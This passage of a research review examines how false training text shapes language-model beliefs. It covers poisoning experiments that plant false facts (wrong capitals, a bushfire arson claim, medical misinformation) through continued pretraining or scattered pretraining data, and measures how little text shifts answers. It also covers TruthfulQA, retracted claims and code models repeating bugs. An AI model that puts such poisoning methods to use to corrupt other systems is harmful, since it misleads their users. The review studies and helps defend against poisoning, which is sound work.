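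As in the SMeL Test, part of the problem is that models don't fully use judgments they can make. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site before answering again. The ratings correlated moderately with experts' ratings (0.41), but this step raised source discernment only to 0.09. Discernment measured against the models' own ratings was 0.46, so the models acted on their judgments to some extent, and those judgments were often wrong. Style may be one reason for these errors. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, by Loru et al., compared six models with experts and ordinary readers as judges of news sites. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, describes a tendency to confuse linguistic form with reliability.

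Ahdritz and Kleiman trace such failures partly to pretraining, where documents have no labels, and suggest adding source addresses to the training text. This is consistent with the experiments with tags and invented newspapers, in which models learned from a source's record when the text identified the source consistently. But neither benchmark measures what a model learned in training. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, although Learn2Discern gives little reason to expect that size alone would improve results.

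Models judge sources much better when the prompt contains the sources' track records. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Every model gave new forecasts more credence when they came from the better forecaster, by 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100. Five of the six also gave more credence to that villager's natural explanations of other events, such as that a fever came from goat pens, but hardly any more to explanations that involved spirits.

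## What happens when false statements are added to training

The experiments on source reliability mostly used invented people and agencies, so the models had no earlier beliefs about them. To see what happens when new text contradicts something a model already knows, researchers write false versions of familiar facts, add a measured amount to the training text, and compare the resulting model with one trained without them. If the training differs only in that text, the text caused any difference in the models' behavior. The cause of a misconception in a commercial model is much harder to establish, because outsiders seldom know what the model was trained on.

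### False versions of well-known facts

Churina and colleagues used continued pretraining, which is further next-token training of a model that has already been pretrained. They chose 52 well-known facts and gave each a plausible false version, such as that Marseille is the capital of France or that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The training passages imitated encyclopedia articles, news reports, forum posts, social media captions and academic papers. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on mixtures in which false passages made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the text.

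In the revised version of the paper, the models gave the planted answer to 5–9% of questions when a tenth of the passages were false, 27–33% when half were, and 55–64% when more than half were. An earlier version reported higher rates, 21–28% at the lowest level and 79–91% at the highest, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact figures. Many answers were neither correct nor planted. At the 10% level, one set of results was 64% correct, 8% planted and 28% something else.

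Beliefs tended to flip abruptly. When the 3-billion-parameter model trained only on false passages, its last layer still scored the true answers slightly higher after 100 training steps, by 0.5 on average. By step 1,161, or about 1.2 million tokens, the false answers led by 4.8, and by the end they led by 7.3. When half the passages were false, the false answers led by 0.6 midway through training and 1.5 at the end. When a tenth were false, the true answers stayed ahead. These are averages, and results varied widely between facts. The model retained some facts even when it trained only on false passages.

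The false answers carried over to other wordings, but unevenly. Churina and colleagues asked about each fact in ten ways. The first saved copy of the model to answer "ball" to the direct hockey question still completed a fill-in-the-blank prompt with a hard disc that slides across ice. The original model was also inconsistent, answering "puck" to the direct question but "no" when asked whether hockey players hit a puck. In Russian, correct answers also became rarer as training went on, but vague or unrelated answers replaced them more often than the planted falsehood did. The loss of the true answer seems to have carried over between languages more easily than the false answer did.

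### From a false answer to a wrong decision

A model that gives a false answer may not rely on that answer in other tasks that depend on the same fact. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters. They trained each model on 1,000 false statements per chosen country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained the comparison models on the same number of true statements in the same positions.

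The direct test compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals after five sentence openings. On average, the eight models gave the false capital a higher probability 95.8–100% of the time.

The indirect test was a game that never appeared in training. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one, and a simple program has to pick the capital using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. Each city on the board corresponds to a different pattern of seven answers, and any two patterns differ in four places. The program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so a single wrong answer can't change the outcome.

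Models trained on false statements led the program to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than their comparison models. The program's tolerance for mistakes explains part of why the difference was so small, but the switch to yes-or-no questions explains most of it. The smallest model favored the false capital 100% of the time in the direct test and 94.5% of the time when all eight cities were options. On single yes-or-no questions that separated the true capital from the false one, before the program corrected any mistakes, it favored the false side only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for the comparison models.

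Larger amounts of false text had effects that the direct test could not register:

| Model | False statements per capital | Preferred the false capital in the direct test | Extra false choices in the game (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 500 | 54.5% | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,000 | 100% | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 100% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 | 99.4% | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,000 | 100% | 4.5 |
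| Gemma-2-9B | 128 | 100% | 6.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 | 98.6% | 10.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4,000 | 99.7% | 17.2 |

For the two larger models, the direct test was already at its ceiling after 128 statements, while the effect on decisions kept growing up to 4,000. (The results for 128 statements come from one run per model, so the 0.3 could easily be noise.)

The direct test can also miss damage. With 500 false statements per capital, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but that preference had shrunk almost to nothing. These 15 facts would have passed the direct test, yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the model's choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

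Wrong choices other than the planted capital also became more common. Gemma-2-9B picked the correct card 88.1% of the time after training on true statements and 61.7% after training on false ones. The planted capital accounts for only 10.3 points of that 26.4-point drop. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the closest overall match may be a third city.

The effect of a false fact on a model's answer can depend on whether the model has to write the fact down first. Tian and Rizoiu asked three of the 1.5-billion-parameter models for the currency or continent of a country's capital, 231 times in all. The models gave the false capital's currency or continent 63 times when told to name the capital first, and once when told to give only the answer.

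### The arson story in the Australian bushfires

A false claim about a real event usually has several parts, and a model can learn some of them without the others. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson during that season's bushfires. The police had reported legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 of them over fires they allegedly lit on purpose.

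Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages based on false posts about the fires, which made up 1.76% of the 256,000 training tokens. They trained one comparison model on corrected versions of the posts and another on neutral text. They trained each version three times and asked every model 12 questions about the fires, ten of which didn't mention arson. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers said that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after the neutral text. The three runs on false posts varied a lot, with 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12.

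Only 7 of those 15 answers contained the false number, 183. Others listed 13 or 133 arrests, so searching for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Some passages combined the correct count of 24 with the phrase "arrests for arson", while others combined 183 with the correct wording about charges.

| Passages in training | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
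|---|---|---|
| 24, charges | 0% | 0% |
| 24, arson arrests | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183, charges | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183, arson arrests | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Each row is based on only 12 answers, but the pattern is clear. Models trained on the arrest wording learned the arrest story, even when that wording appeared next to a correct number. They never described anyone as charged, whereas models trained on the other wording did so in at least half of their answers.

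The models that received the false posts also repeated the exact number less often as training went on. When asked how many people police had charged, they gave 183 in 22 of 48 answers a quarter of the way through training, and in 3 of 48 by the end. But most of the early answers of 183 had become 133, which is just as wrong for deciding whether the count is above 50 or 100. Across those two thresholds, wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96.

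The false posts were not the only cause of those wrong decisions. The model that received neutral text also made 68 wrong decisions out of 96, often because it answered 133. All versions had trained on some truthful passages that gave 183 as the total for legal action, and the models may have attached a garbled form of that number to the charges. But the model that received corrected posts made 48 wrong decisions, which suggests that the false posts did increase the number of errors.

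### Whether later training removes a false belief

Churina and colleagues copied activations from a less corrupted copy of a model into a more corrupted one. This often moved the more corrupted model's answer back towards the truth, but by less when the false preference was strong. This shows that some of the damage is in particular layers. A developer could not make this repair by adding better text, and they did not test whether clean text would reverse the changes they had caused.

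Tian and Rizoiu trained the models further on clean text that left out the affected facts, but this didn't help. In one set of runs, 121 of 165 answers began with the false city before this training, and 146 did after it. Training on the correct facts brought the preference for the true capital back to nearly 99%. In single runs with Llama and Gemma models, the false answers did not return after training on another 512,000 tokens of unrelated text.

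Correction made models worse at the game in one version of the experiment, where the false statements had replaced the true ones instead of appearing alongside them. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons, but picked the right card in the game only 10.8% of the time, which is about chance. Models that received the same correction without ever training on the falsehoods scored 88.4%. The paper describes this as correction restoring the fact but not the decisions built on it. However, the models trained on falsehoods had scored 81.1–93.5% in the game before the correction, so the drop came from the combination of false training and correction. It also occurred in only one small model. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they do on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%, and the models trained on falsehoods were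 not consistently worse than the others.

A correction in the prompt can also change the answer, but only for that conversation. When prompts about the bushfires explained the difference between legal action and arson charges, none of 12 answers claimed that police had arrested people for arson.

### False text mixed into pretraining

Continued pretraining adds the false text at the end, when a model already has most of its knowledge. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with the false text scattered at random through the other documents. The models came in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. The added text made up 0.1% of the total and favored one side in 100 comparisons. Fifty compared products, such as two brands of printer, and fifty contradicted a fact, such as the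 fact that Africa is larger than Europe.

After post-training, the researchers gave each model questions it had not seen in training and checked whether the planted answer was more likely than its opposite. For both products and facts, this was true more often in models trained with the added text than in models trained without it, by at most about 25 percentage points. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave invented areas for both states.

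This fits the earlier evidence that post-training leaves stored facts mostly in place. But these models were weak. They had trained on only 5% of the data used for the original versions, and the largest scored 25% on a set of hard science questions, about the same as guessing. Some of the false text may therefore have filled gaps in their knowledge instead of overturning a belief. The false text was also a large amount even at 0.1% of the training data. It came to 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if the researchers divided it evenly. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts only for an unrelated effect, so their results don't show how little text would change a belief.

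In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues, medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training set raised harmful completions by 4.8% on prompts meant to draw them out, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* specifies that the share refers to training tokens, or one token in 100,000. Tian and Rizoiu report that the comparison was with models that had not received the misinformation, and that clinicians judged the passages without knowing which model had produced them. The increase is small, but it came from very little added text, and in medicine a few more harmful answers matter.

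Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon who led the work, told NYU Langone, his hospital, that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data". His team also built a check that compares a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. It works on finished answers and doesn't change the model's beliefs.

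Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. Alber's affected models did as well as the others on standard language benchmarks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o scored about as well on medical benchmarks after training on false medical examples as on correct ones. A benchmark of thousands of questions may contain none about the affected fact.

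### Damage beyond the planted fact

False statements might also weaken a model's general ability to tell true from false. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested this with probes on two Llama-3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model trained on between 40,000 and 80,000 artificial documents that treated one false claim as true. The researcher then used a probe to score 40 simple statements unrelated to the claim, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China, from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The results for the larger model were:

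| Training text | Average score, true statements | Average score, false statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Wrong baking instructions | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| An invented dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics that depends on location | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
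| Ordinary math problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Training on each of the three false claims narrowed the gap, by 0.15 on average, while training on the two kinds of dialogue did not change it. But ordinary math problems narrowed it by 0.13, more than the wrong baking instructions did, so the change may come from training on unusual or specialized text, whether or not it is false. Fitting a new probe after training did not restore the gap, so a shift in the old probe's direction can't fully explain the change.

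The larger model's score for the false baking claim rose by 0.38, while its scores for statements that would follow from the claim hardly changed. The smaller model's scores rose by 0.53 for the claim and 0.27 for its consequences.

Comparison models are just as important for judging the effect on general ability. Churina and colleagues attribute a severe loss on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, to false passages, but their 3-billion-parameter model lost about as much when it trained on clean text for the same length of time. Its score fell from 0.53 to averages between 0.37 and 0.41 with the false passages, and by 0.15 to 0.17 with the clean text. Tian and Rizoiu used MMLU, a large exam that covers many subjects. Their 9-billion-parameter model lost 4.39 points after training on a false claim about a capital city, only 0.31 more than a matching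 model that trained on the true one, and that difference is within the margin of error. In both cases, most of the loss seems to come from the extra training.

### Planted errors and ordinary errors

The false text in these experiments is far more concentrated than errors on the web. In the capitals game with small Qwen models, false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens at the 1,000-statement level. The false statements were also consistent with each other, so they resembled shared errors rather than random ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effects of typos or isolated slips.

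Correct statements in the training text also limit the effect of ordinary errors. The capitals experiment allows a rough estimate of how much, because the training text for the small Qwen models also contained 465 true statements about each capital. Adding 500 false ones made 52% of the statements false, and the models then preferred the false capital 54.5% of the time. Adding 1,000 made 68% false, and the models preferred the false capital every time. Belief changed at about the point where false statements began to outnumber true ones, as it would in a model whose beliefs follow the relative frequency of statements in its training text.

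But that calculation leaves out the models' earlier training. Their pretraining data presumably named Paris as the capital of France many thousands of times, yet the thousand new sentences seem to have had much more influence because they came last. An ordinary misconception lacks this advantage because it is scattered through the training data along with its corrections. The experiments that scattered false text through pretraining are closer to that situation, and they found smaller effects than the direct tests after continued pretraining, although they measured the effects differently.

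The experiments may understate the risk for obscure facts. Most of them added false statements about things that nearly every source gets right, such as the capital of France. Far fewer pages give the correct floor count for a New York skyscraper, so a handful of copies of a wrong count could outnumber them.

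## Common misconceptions in model answers

In the experiments with planted text, researchers chose each falsehood and knew how often it appeared. They don't have this information for misconceptions that people really hold, so they have mostly asked models questions and looked for familiar mistakes in the answers. The best-known test is TruthfulQA, from the 2021 paper that introduced the term "imitative falsehood". One of its questions is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that you may develop arthritis.

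### The TruthfulQA questions

Lin and colleagues wrote all 817 questions, in 38 categories that include health, law, superstitions and conspiracies. They began with questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more of the same kind without trying them on the model. Because they were looking for questions that models get wrong, a low score on the test doesn't mean that a model is usually wrong about other things.

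The models answered at a temperature of zero, a setting at which a model always gives the majority answer, even when it is wrong. Lin and colleagues graded the answers without knowing which model had produced them. They gave each answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed truth score, such as 0.9 for "mostly true" and 0.1 for a mixture of true and false. Answers scoring 0.5 or more counted as true. The standard was literal truth about the real world, so a claim that holds only within astrology counted as false. "I have no comment" counted as true because it asserts nothing false. A model could therefore get a perfect truth score by declining every question, so they also graded whether each answer was informative.

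For comparison, one person answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each.

| Who answered | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 79.4% |
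| GPT-3, 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 21.4% | 41.9% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |

The "helpful" prompt described a professor who avoids common myths and replies "I have no comment" unless completely certain. It nearly tripled GPT-3's share of true answers, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. The prompt mostly made GPT-3 decline questions it would otherwise have answered falsely.

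### Why larger models did worse

Larger models do better on most tests, but in all four model families that Lin and colleagues studied, the largest model was less truthful than the smallest. They attribute this pattern, which they call inverse scaling, to larger models reproducing their training text more faithfully, so that they make fewer mistakes from lack of knowledge but repeat more of the mistakes people make. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

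The small model's answer in the mirror example, however, is true only because it contains no information. Among informative answers, the true share was 20%, 22%, 20% and 19% from the smallest GPT-3 to the largest, so it hardly changed. The larger models gave more false answers mainly because they answered more often. The drop in truthfulness from 37% to 20% therefore exaggerates the effect, though Lin and colleagues could still be right about the cause, since a small model's false answers may be nonsense while a large model's are popular myths.

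The multiple-choice version is better evidence because it compares the probabilities a model gives to prepared true and false answers, so a model can't raise its score with empty answers. The largest GPT-Neo/J model (6 billion parameters) still scored 12 points below the smallest (125 million), and no model did significantly better than guessing.

The decline with size did not last. An appendix to the paper adds four newer models, which had extra training, better-filtered text or access to a web browser. They did better, and among the largest versions, scores rose with size. The most informative case is Anthropic's early model, which its developers had trained to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. Without that training, it showed the same decline as GPT-3. The training seems to have changed which of the available answers the model gave,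 as Joshi and colleagues' work on truthful personas would suggest, and it probably didn't remove the myths the model had absorbed.

### Imitation or misreading

A model can also give a false answer because it misreads an oddly worded question. This was a serious possibility here, since keeping only the questions that GPT-3 failed would also select for confusing ones. Lin and colleagues therefore made control questions by changing one to three words in each original, which removed the myth but kept the form. GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, but correctly answered that mops can be used for cleaning floors. It also answered that people can turn into pillars of salt, but not into trees. Larger models were more truthful than smaller ones on the control questions, so the form of the questions can't explain why they were less truthful on the originals.

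Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. GPT-3 gave three seconds as a goldfish's memory span under both wordings. The errors also appeared in models that had not been used to choose the questions. On 83% of the questions, at least two of the four families' largest models gave a false, informative answer. On the 380 questions that nobody had tried on GPT-3 beforehand, its average truth score still fell from 0.378 for the smallest version to 0.284 for the largest, a somewhat smaller drop than on the whole test.

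Together these checks make misreading an unlikely explanation for most of the errors, but they don't show that each false answer is a human misconception. GPT-3's description of a monkey's paw as a talisman that grants wishes repeats a well-known horror story, which few readers believe. Other questions assume something false, such as why you shouldn't sit close to the television, and a model's false answer may simply follow from that assumption. The checks are also indirect, because they compare answers with each other and not with the training text.

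### Recent scores and their weaknesses

More recent models do much better. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on twelve multiple-choice tests. The models averaged about 77% on TruthfulQA. The best probably scored well above that, since the models' averages over all twelve tests ranged from 53% to 88%. Newer models have since replaced them, so 77% is likely to be low for the best models of late 2026. Public leaderboards are a worse guide. In May 2026 the top TruthfulQA score on one of them was 66.9%, from a model with only 8 billion parameters, which suggests that the leading developers no longer report results there.

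One criticism of the test is that the form of an answer can reveal whether it is true. The original multiple-choice version often listed several wordings of the same myth, and if two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only correct one. Lin and colleagues responded in 2025 with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found a similar weakness in this version. They reduced each answer to six features, such as its length, amount of hedging and number of negative words. A simple classifier given only these features, without the question, labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Negative words were the most useful clue. The word "nothing" appears in 61 of the true answers and none of the false ones, because the truth about a superstition is often that nothing happens.

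Balepur and colleagues think that strong models rarely need such clues. They showed three models only the answer options, and the majority choice was right on 83% of the questions. But the models could usually guess the missing question too. For example, a pair of answers about broken mirrors and bad luck makes the question obvious. Only 6% of the questions had a correct choice without a matching guess. The ten tested models scored 60% on those and 78% on the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if shortcuts were inflating the results. A model that can reconstruct the question may still have chosen its answer by form, so these results don't rule out that models relied on form for many questions, but they make it less likely.

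The risk is greater when researchers use the test for training. Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs that reversed the usual style, making the false answer the long, hedged one with the "no". A classifier trained on a small Llama model's activations on TruthfulQA picked the true answer in only 26.7% of these pairs. When trained on a cleaned set of 476 TruthfulQA pairs, in which style gave almost no clue to the true answer, it got 45.0%. The two versions did about equally well on pairs written in a natural style. Five of the nine classifiers did significantly better on the reversed pairs when trained on the cleaned set. This adds to the doubt about Joshi and colleagues' result with Alpaca.

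Models may also have seen the test questions in training. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of the TruthfulQA items on the web, word for word or nearly so, and their search tended to miss copies. Models did no better on these items (76%) than on the rest (78%), but this is only weak evidence that leakage didn't raise scores. The entire test has been in a public file since 2021, so models may have trained on the items the search missed too, and leakage could have raised both figures.

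Some of the official answers are also disputable. An outside checker disagreed with 7 of 100, partly through haste, and Lin and colleagues estimate that careful readers would reject the official answer on 2 to 6% of questions. They reworded 43 questions as a result. Because some answers are disputable, a gap of a few points between two high-scoring models means little. Poor wording may matter more than wrong labels. Balepur and colleagues' AI judges judged that 97% of the items break at least two rules for writing exam questions, such as avoiding ambiguity. Models scored 77% on those items and 93% on the few others. With so few items in the second group, easier subject matter could explain the difference, but unclear questions probably cause some of the remaining errors.

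Despite these criticisms, the 2021 result still holds in a limited form. Models trained mainly to predict text repeated well-known myths, and making them larger did not help at the time. High scores today are harder to interpret because developers know these myths and can train models not to repeat them. A model could learn the right answers to all 817 questions and still repeat a misconception that fewer people have corrected.

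Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, avoided the leakage problem by testing models on 60 new questions based on 30 common misunderstandings of the programming language Python. Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models answered every question correctly, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 50 correctly. When told to answer like a student with the misconception, Opus 5 gave the expected wrong answer 96.7% of the time, so it can evidently produce the error but doesn't do so by default. The perfect scores may not carry over to medicine or history, because Python has exact rules that a model can apply step by step, while in those subjects it has to rely more on what it has read.

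### Claims from retracted papers

Scientific claims can also circulate after a journal has retracted the paper behind them. For *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) selected 217 papers that had attracted a lot of online attention and were retracted or under some other serious concern. They asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to judge the quality of each paper 30 times. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and it gave 190 of the papers fairly high scores.

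The team then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted papers was true. It answered yes or leaned towards yes about two thirds of the time. At least one of the claims it affirmed had been known to be false for more than a decade.

The frequency of claims in the training text would explain this well. A striking paper produces news stories, blog posts and citations that repeat its claim, while the retraction may be a short notice that few people link to. Wikipedia has also left citations of retracted papers uncorrected for long periods. But the two-thirds figure can't measure inherited error without a comparison. A retracted claim isn't always false, since journals also retract papers for misconduct or faulty methods, and a model that tends to say yes would endorse many claims from any source. 4o-mini was also a small, cheap model, so stronger models may do better.

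### False assumptions in patients' questions

People's questions to a model can also contain misconceptions. For example, a patient might ask how to prepare for chemotherapy because they mistakenly believe that every cancer patient needs it. An answer that describes chemotherapy accurately can still leave that belief uncorrected.

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) began with questions from real cancer patients. Three cancer physicians found the models' answers generally accurate, but the models often failed to notice a false assumption in the question. The team then built a set of 585 expert-checked questions with such assumptions. No model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected the assumption more than 43% of the time. The questions were designed to be difficult for models, so the failure rate with ordinary patients is probably lower.

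Automatically tuned prompts that instruct a model to check for false assumptions raised the correction rate to 80%. But with these prompts, the models also flagged false assumptions in 41% of 150 questions that physicians had confirmed contained none, and their scores on other medical tests fell by a tenth.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common false assumptions are. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 questions from patients contain one. At these rates, a suspicious model would catch 80 of them and wrongly challenge 369 of the 900 sound questions. About four in five of its warnings would be mistaken, and patients might reasonably learn to ignore them.

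A model that fails to correct a patient's false assumption doesn't necessarily believe it. Slocum and colleagues' model rejected a false law of gravity that it had used to solve problems. Similarly, a model may reject a false assumption about cancer when asked about it directly, yet still answer a question that relies on it. Testing for this would require pairing Zhu and colleagues' questions with direct questions about the same facts. The distinction matters because cleaner training text could correct a false belief but would do little to change a tendency to accept users' assumptions.

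### Tracing an answer to training text

Outsiders can check whether a false answer appears in the training text of the OLMo models, the predecessors of Olmo 3, because the developers publish everything the models trained on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches this text for passages that match a model's answer word for word. For one model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

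The search is fast because it uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. To find the longest match starting at a given word in the answer, the software finds where the text from that word onward would fall in the index and compares it with the entries on either side. It does this for every starting point in parallel and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

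Most of these matches are ordinary phrases, so the tool keeps only the most distinctive ones. For a stretch of tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_n$, it computes

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i)$$

where $p(t_i)$ is how frequent each token is in the training text. The product is small for long stretches and for rare words. The tool keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the conversation. In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The user could open a page with the same words, see its address and decide whether to trust it.

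Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the answer. A page that debunks the knuckle-cracking myth will often state it in full, so a search for the claim would find the correction too. When a phrase has more than ten matches, the tool shows a random ten. The search also misses paraphrases, and the model may have learned the myth from thousands of pages that word it differently, so finding no match doesn't rule out the training data as the source.

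To establish that the suspected pages caused an answer, researchers would have to retrain the model without them. Influence functions require less computation and use the model's internal calculations to estimate how much each training example affected an answer, but Liu and colleagues consider them impractical for training data of trillions of tokens.

The index could also help researchers test whether models repeat a misconception more often when more pages contain it. TruthfulQA didn't measure this, and neither did the studies of retracted papers and cancer questions. Researchers could take a few hundred misconceptions, count the pages in an open training set that assert or deny each one, and compare the counts with the model's answers. The index makes it easy to count exact phrases, but it would be hard to recognize paraphrases and to separate pages that repeat a myth from those that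 correct it.

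## How code models repeat human bugs

Errors are easier to trace from training data to a model's output in code than in prose. Programmers usually keep every saved version of a file, so both a buggy line and its correction stay on record, and the two often differ by only a few characters. Researchers can search the training data for each line, give a model the code that came before it, and see which one the model writes.

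### Searching the training data for both versions

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) did this with 16,899 single-statement bugs from open-source Java projects, each paired with its fix. They mainly tested the StarCoder2 models, which are unusual in having public training data, a 68-terabyte collection of code called the Stack v2.

To search the data quickly, the team used an index that splits each file into consecutive 50-character pieces, ignoring spaces, and stores a fingerprint of each. Any 99-character passage must contain at least one whole piece. When a line was shorter than 99 characters, the team added surrounding code on both sides. The matching piece may then cover only half of the line and miss the half where the bug and the fix differ, so some pairs may count as having both versions in the data when only one was there.

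The table shows the four groups. The last two columns give the share of pairs in which StarCoder2-7B favored the fix, according to two measures of probability.

| Versions in the training data | Pairs | Fix favored, least likely token | Fix favored, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11,286 (67%) | 76% | 57% |
| Only the fix | 2,335 (14%) | 68% | 62% |
| Both | 2,169 (13%) | 73% | 51% |
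| Only the bug | 1,109 (7%) | 78% | 44% |

When only one version appeared in the data, it was the fix about twice as often as the bug. This makes sense, because once somebody fixes a bug, later versions of the project contain only the fix.

The researchers had each model complete every line five times, at a temperature of 0.8, and counted exact matches to the bug or the fix. The models wrote the bug substantially more often than the fix, even though fixes were more common in the training data. This was true whether the data contained only the bug, only the fix, both or neither. The gap was largest when only the bug was in the data and smallest when neither version was. StarCoder2-7B did about as badly with both versions in the data as with only the bug. When only the fix was there, the StarCoder2 models wrote it modestly more often, but SmolLM3, a small general-purpose model trained partly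 on the same code, hardly improved. Size made little difference among StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters.

Copying can't be the whole explanation, since models also favored the bug over its fix when neither version was in the training data. The groups also differ in how long the bugs lasted. Bugs that appeared in the data without their fix had survived an average of 14,152 saved changes to their project, compared with 4,735 for bugs where neither version appeared. A bug that lasts that long may look right to most programmers, and a model might write it often even if it wasn't in the training data.

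### Why probabilities and generated code disagree

The fix scores higher in every group in the "least likely token" column, but this need not contradict these results. That column scores each version only by the probability of its least likely token. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a bug probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and those of the fix 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The fix scores higher, at 0.3 to 0.2. But the probability of writing a whole line is the product of its token probabilities, which is 0.162 for the bug and 0.075 for the fix. At a temperature of 1, the model would write the bug about twice as often.

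The geometric mean is that product adjusted for length, so it is closer to what determines the output. It also changes with exposure as expected, favoring the fix 62% of the time when the data contained only the fix and 44% when it contained only the bug. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude from the least-likely-token measure that the models "know" the fix should be more likely. That seems too generous, because that measure favored the fix more often when the data contained only the bug than when it contained only the fix.

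The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the discrepancy. Even the geometric mean favored the fix in 57% of pairs where neither version was in the data, yet the models wrote more bugs than fixes. This is probably because the probability comparison counts every pair equally, including those where the model would almost never write either version. Exact matches come mostly from lines that are easy to predict, and on those lines the bug may be the more obvious continuation.

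### Bugs that look like the obvious next line

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in better-known models. For each of 546 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs, the researchers gave seven models the code before the faulty line and compared the line each model wrote next with both the bug and the fix. They counted a completion as buggy if it matched the bug or was closer to it, as correct if it matched the fix or was closer to it, and as neither if it resembled neither. On average, each model produced 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones.

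GPT-4o reproduced the historical bug exactly in 27.84% of its completions. (One passage of the paper describes this figure as a share of the model's bugs, but by the paper's counts that share is 82.61%.) The researchers also tested GPT-4o on ConDefects, a collection of faults from late 2021 to 2023 that is less likely to be in training data. They tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the older bugs.

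| Model and collection | Exact copy of the bug | Exact copy of the fix | All buggy | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Defects4J | 27.8% | 27.7% | 33.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o, ConDefects | 6.2% | 11.2% | 29.9% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Defects4J | 11.9% | 13.9% | 32.6% | 35.2% |

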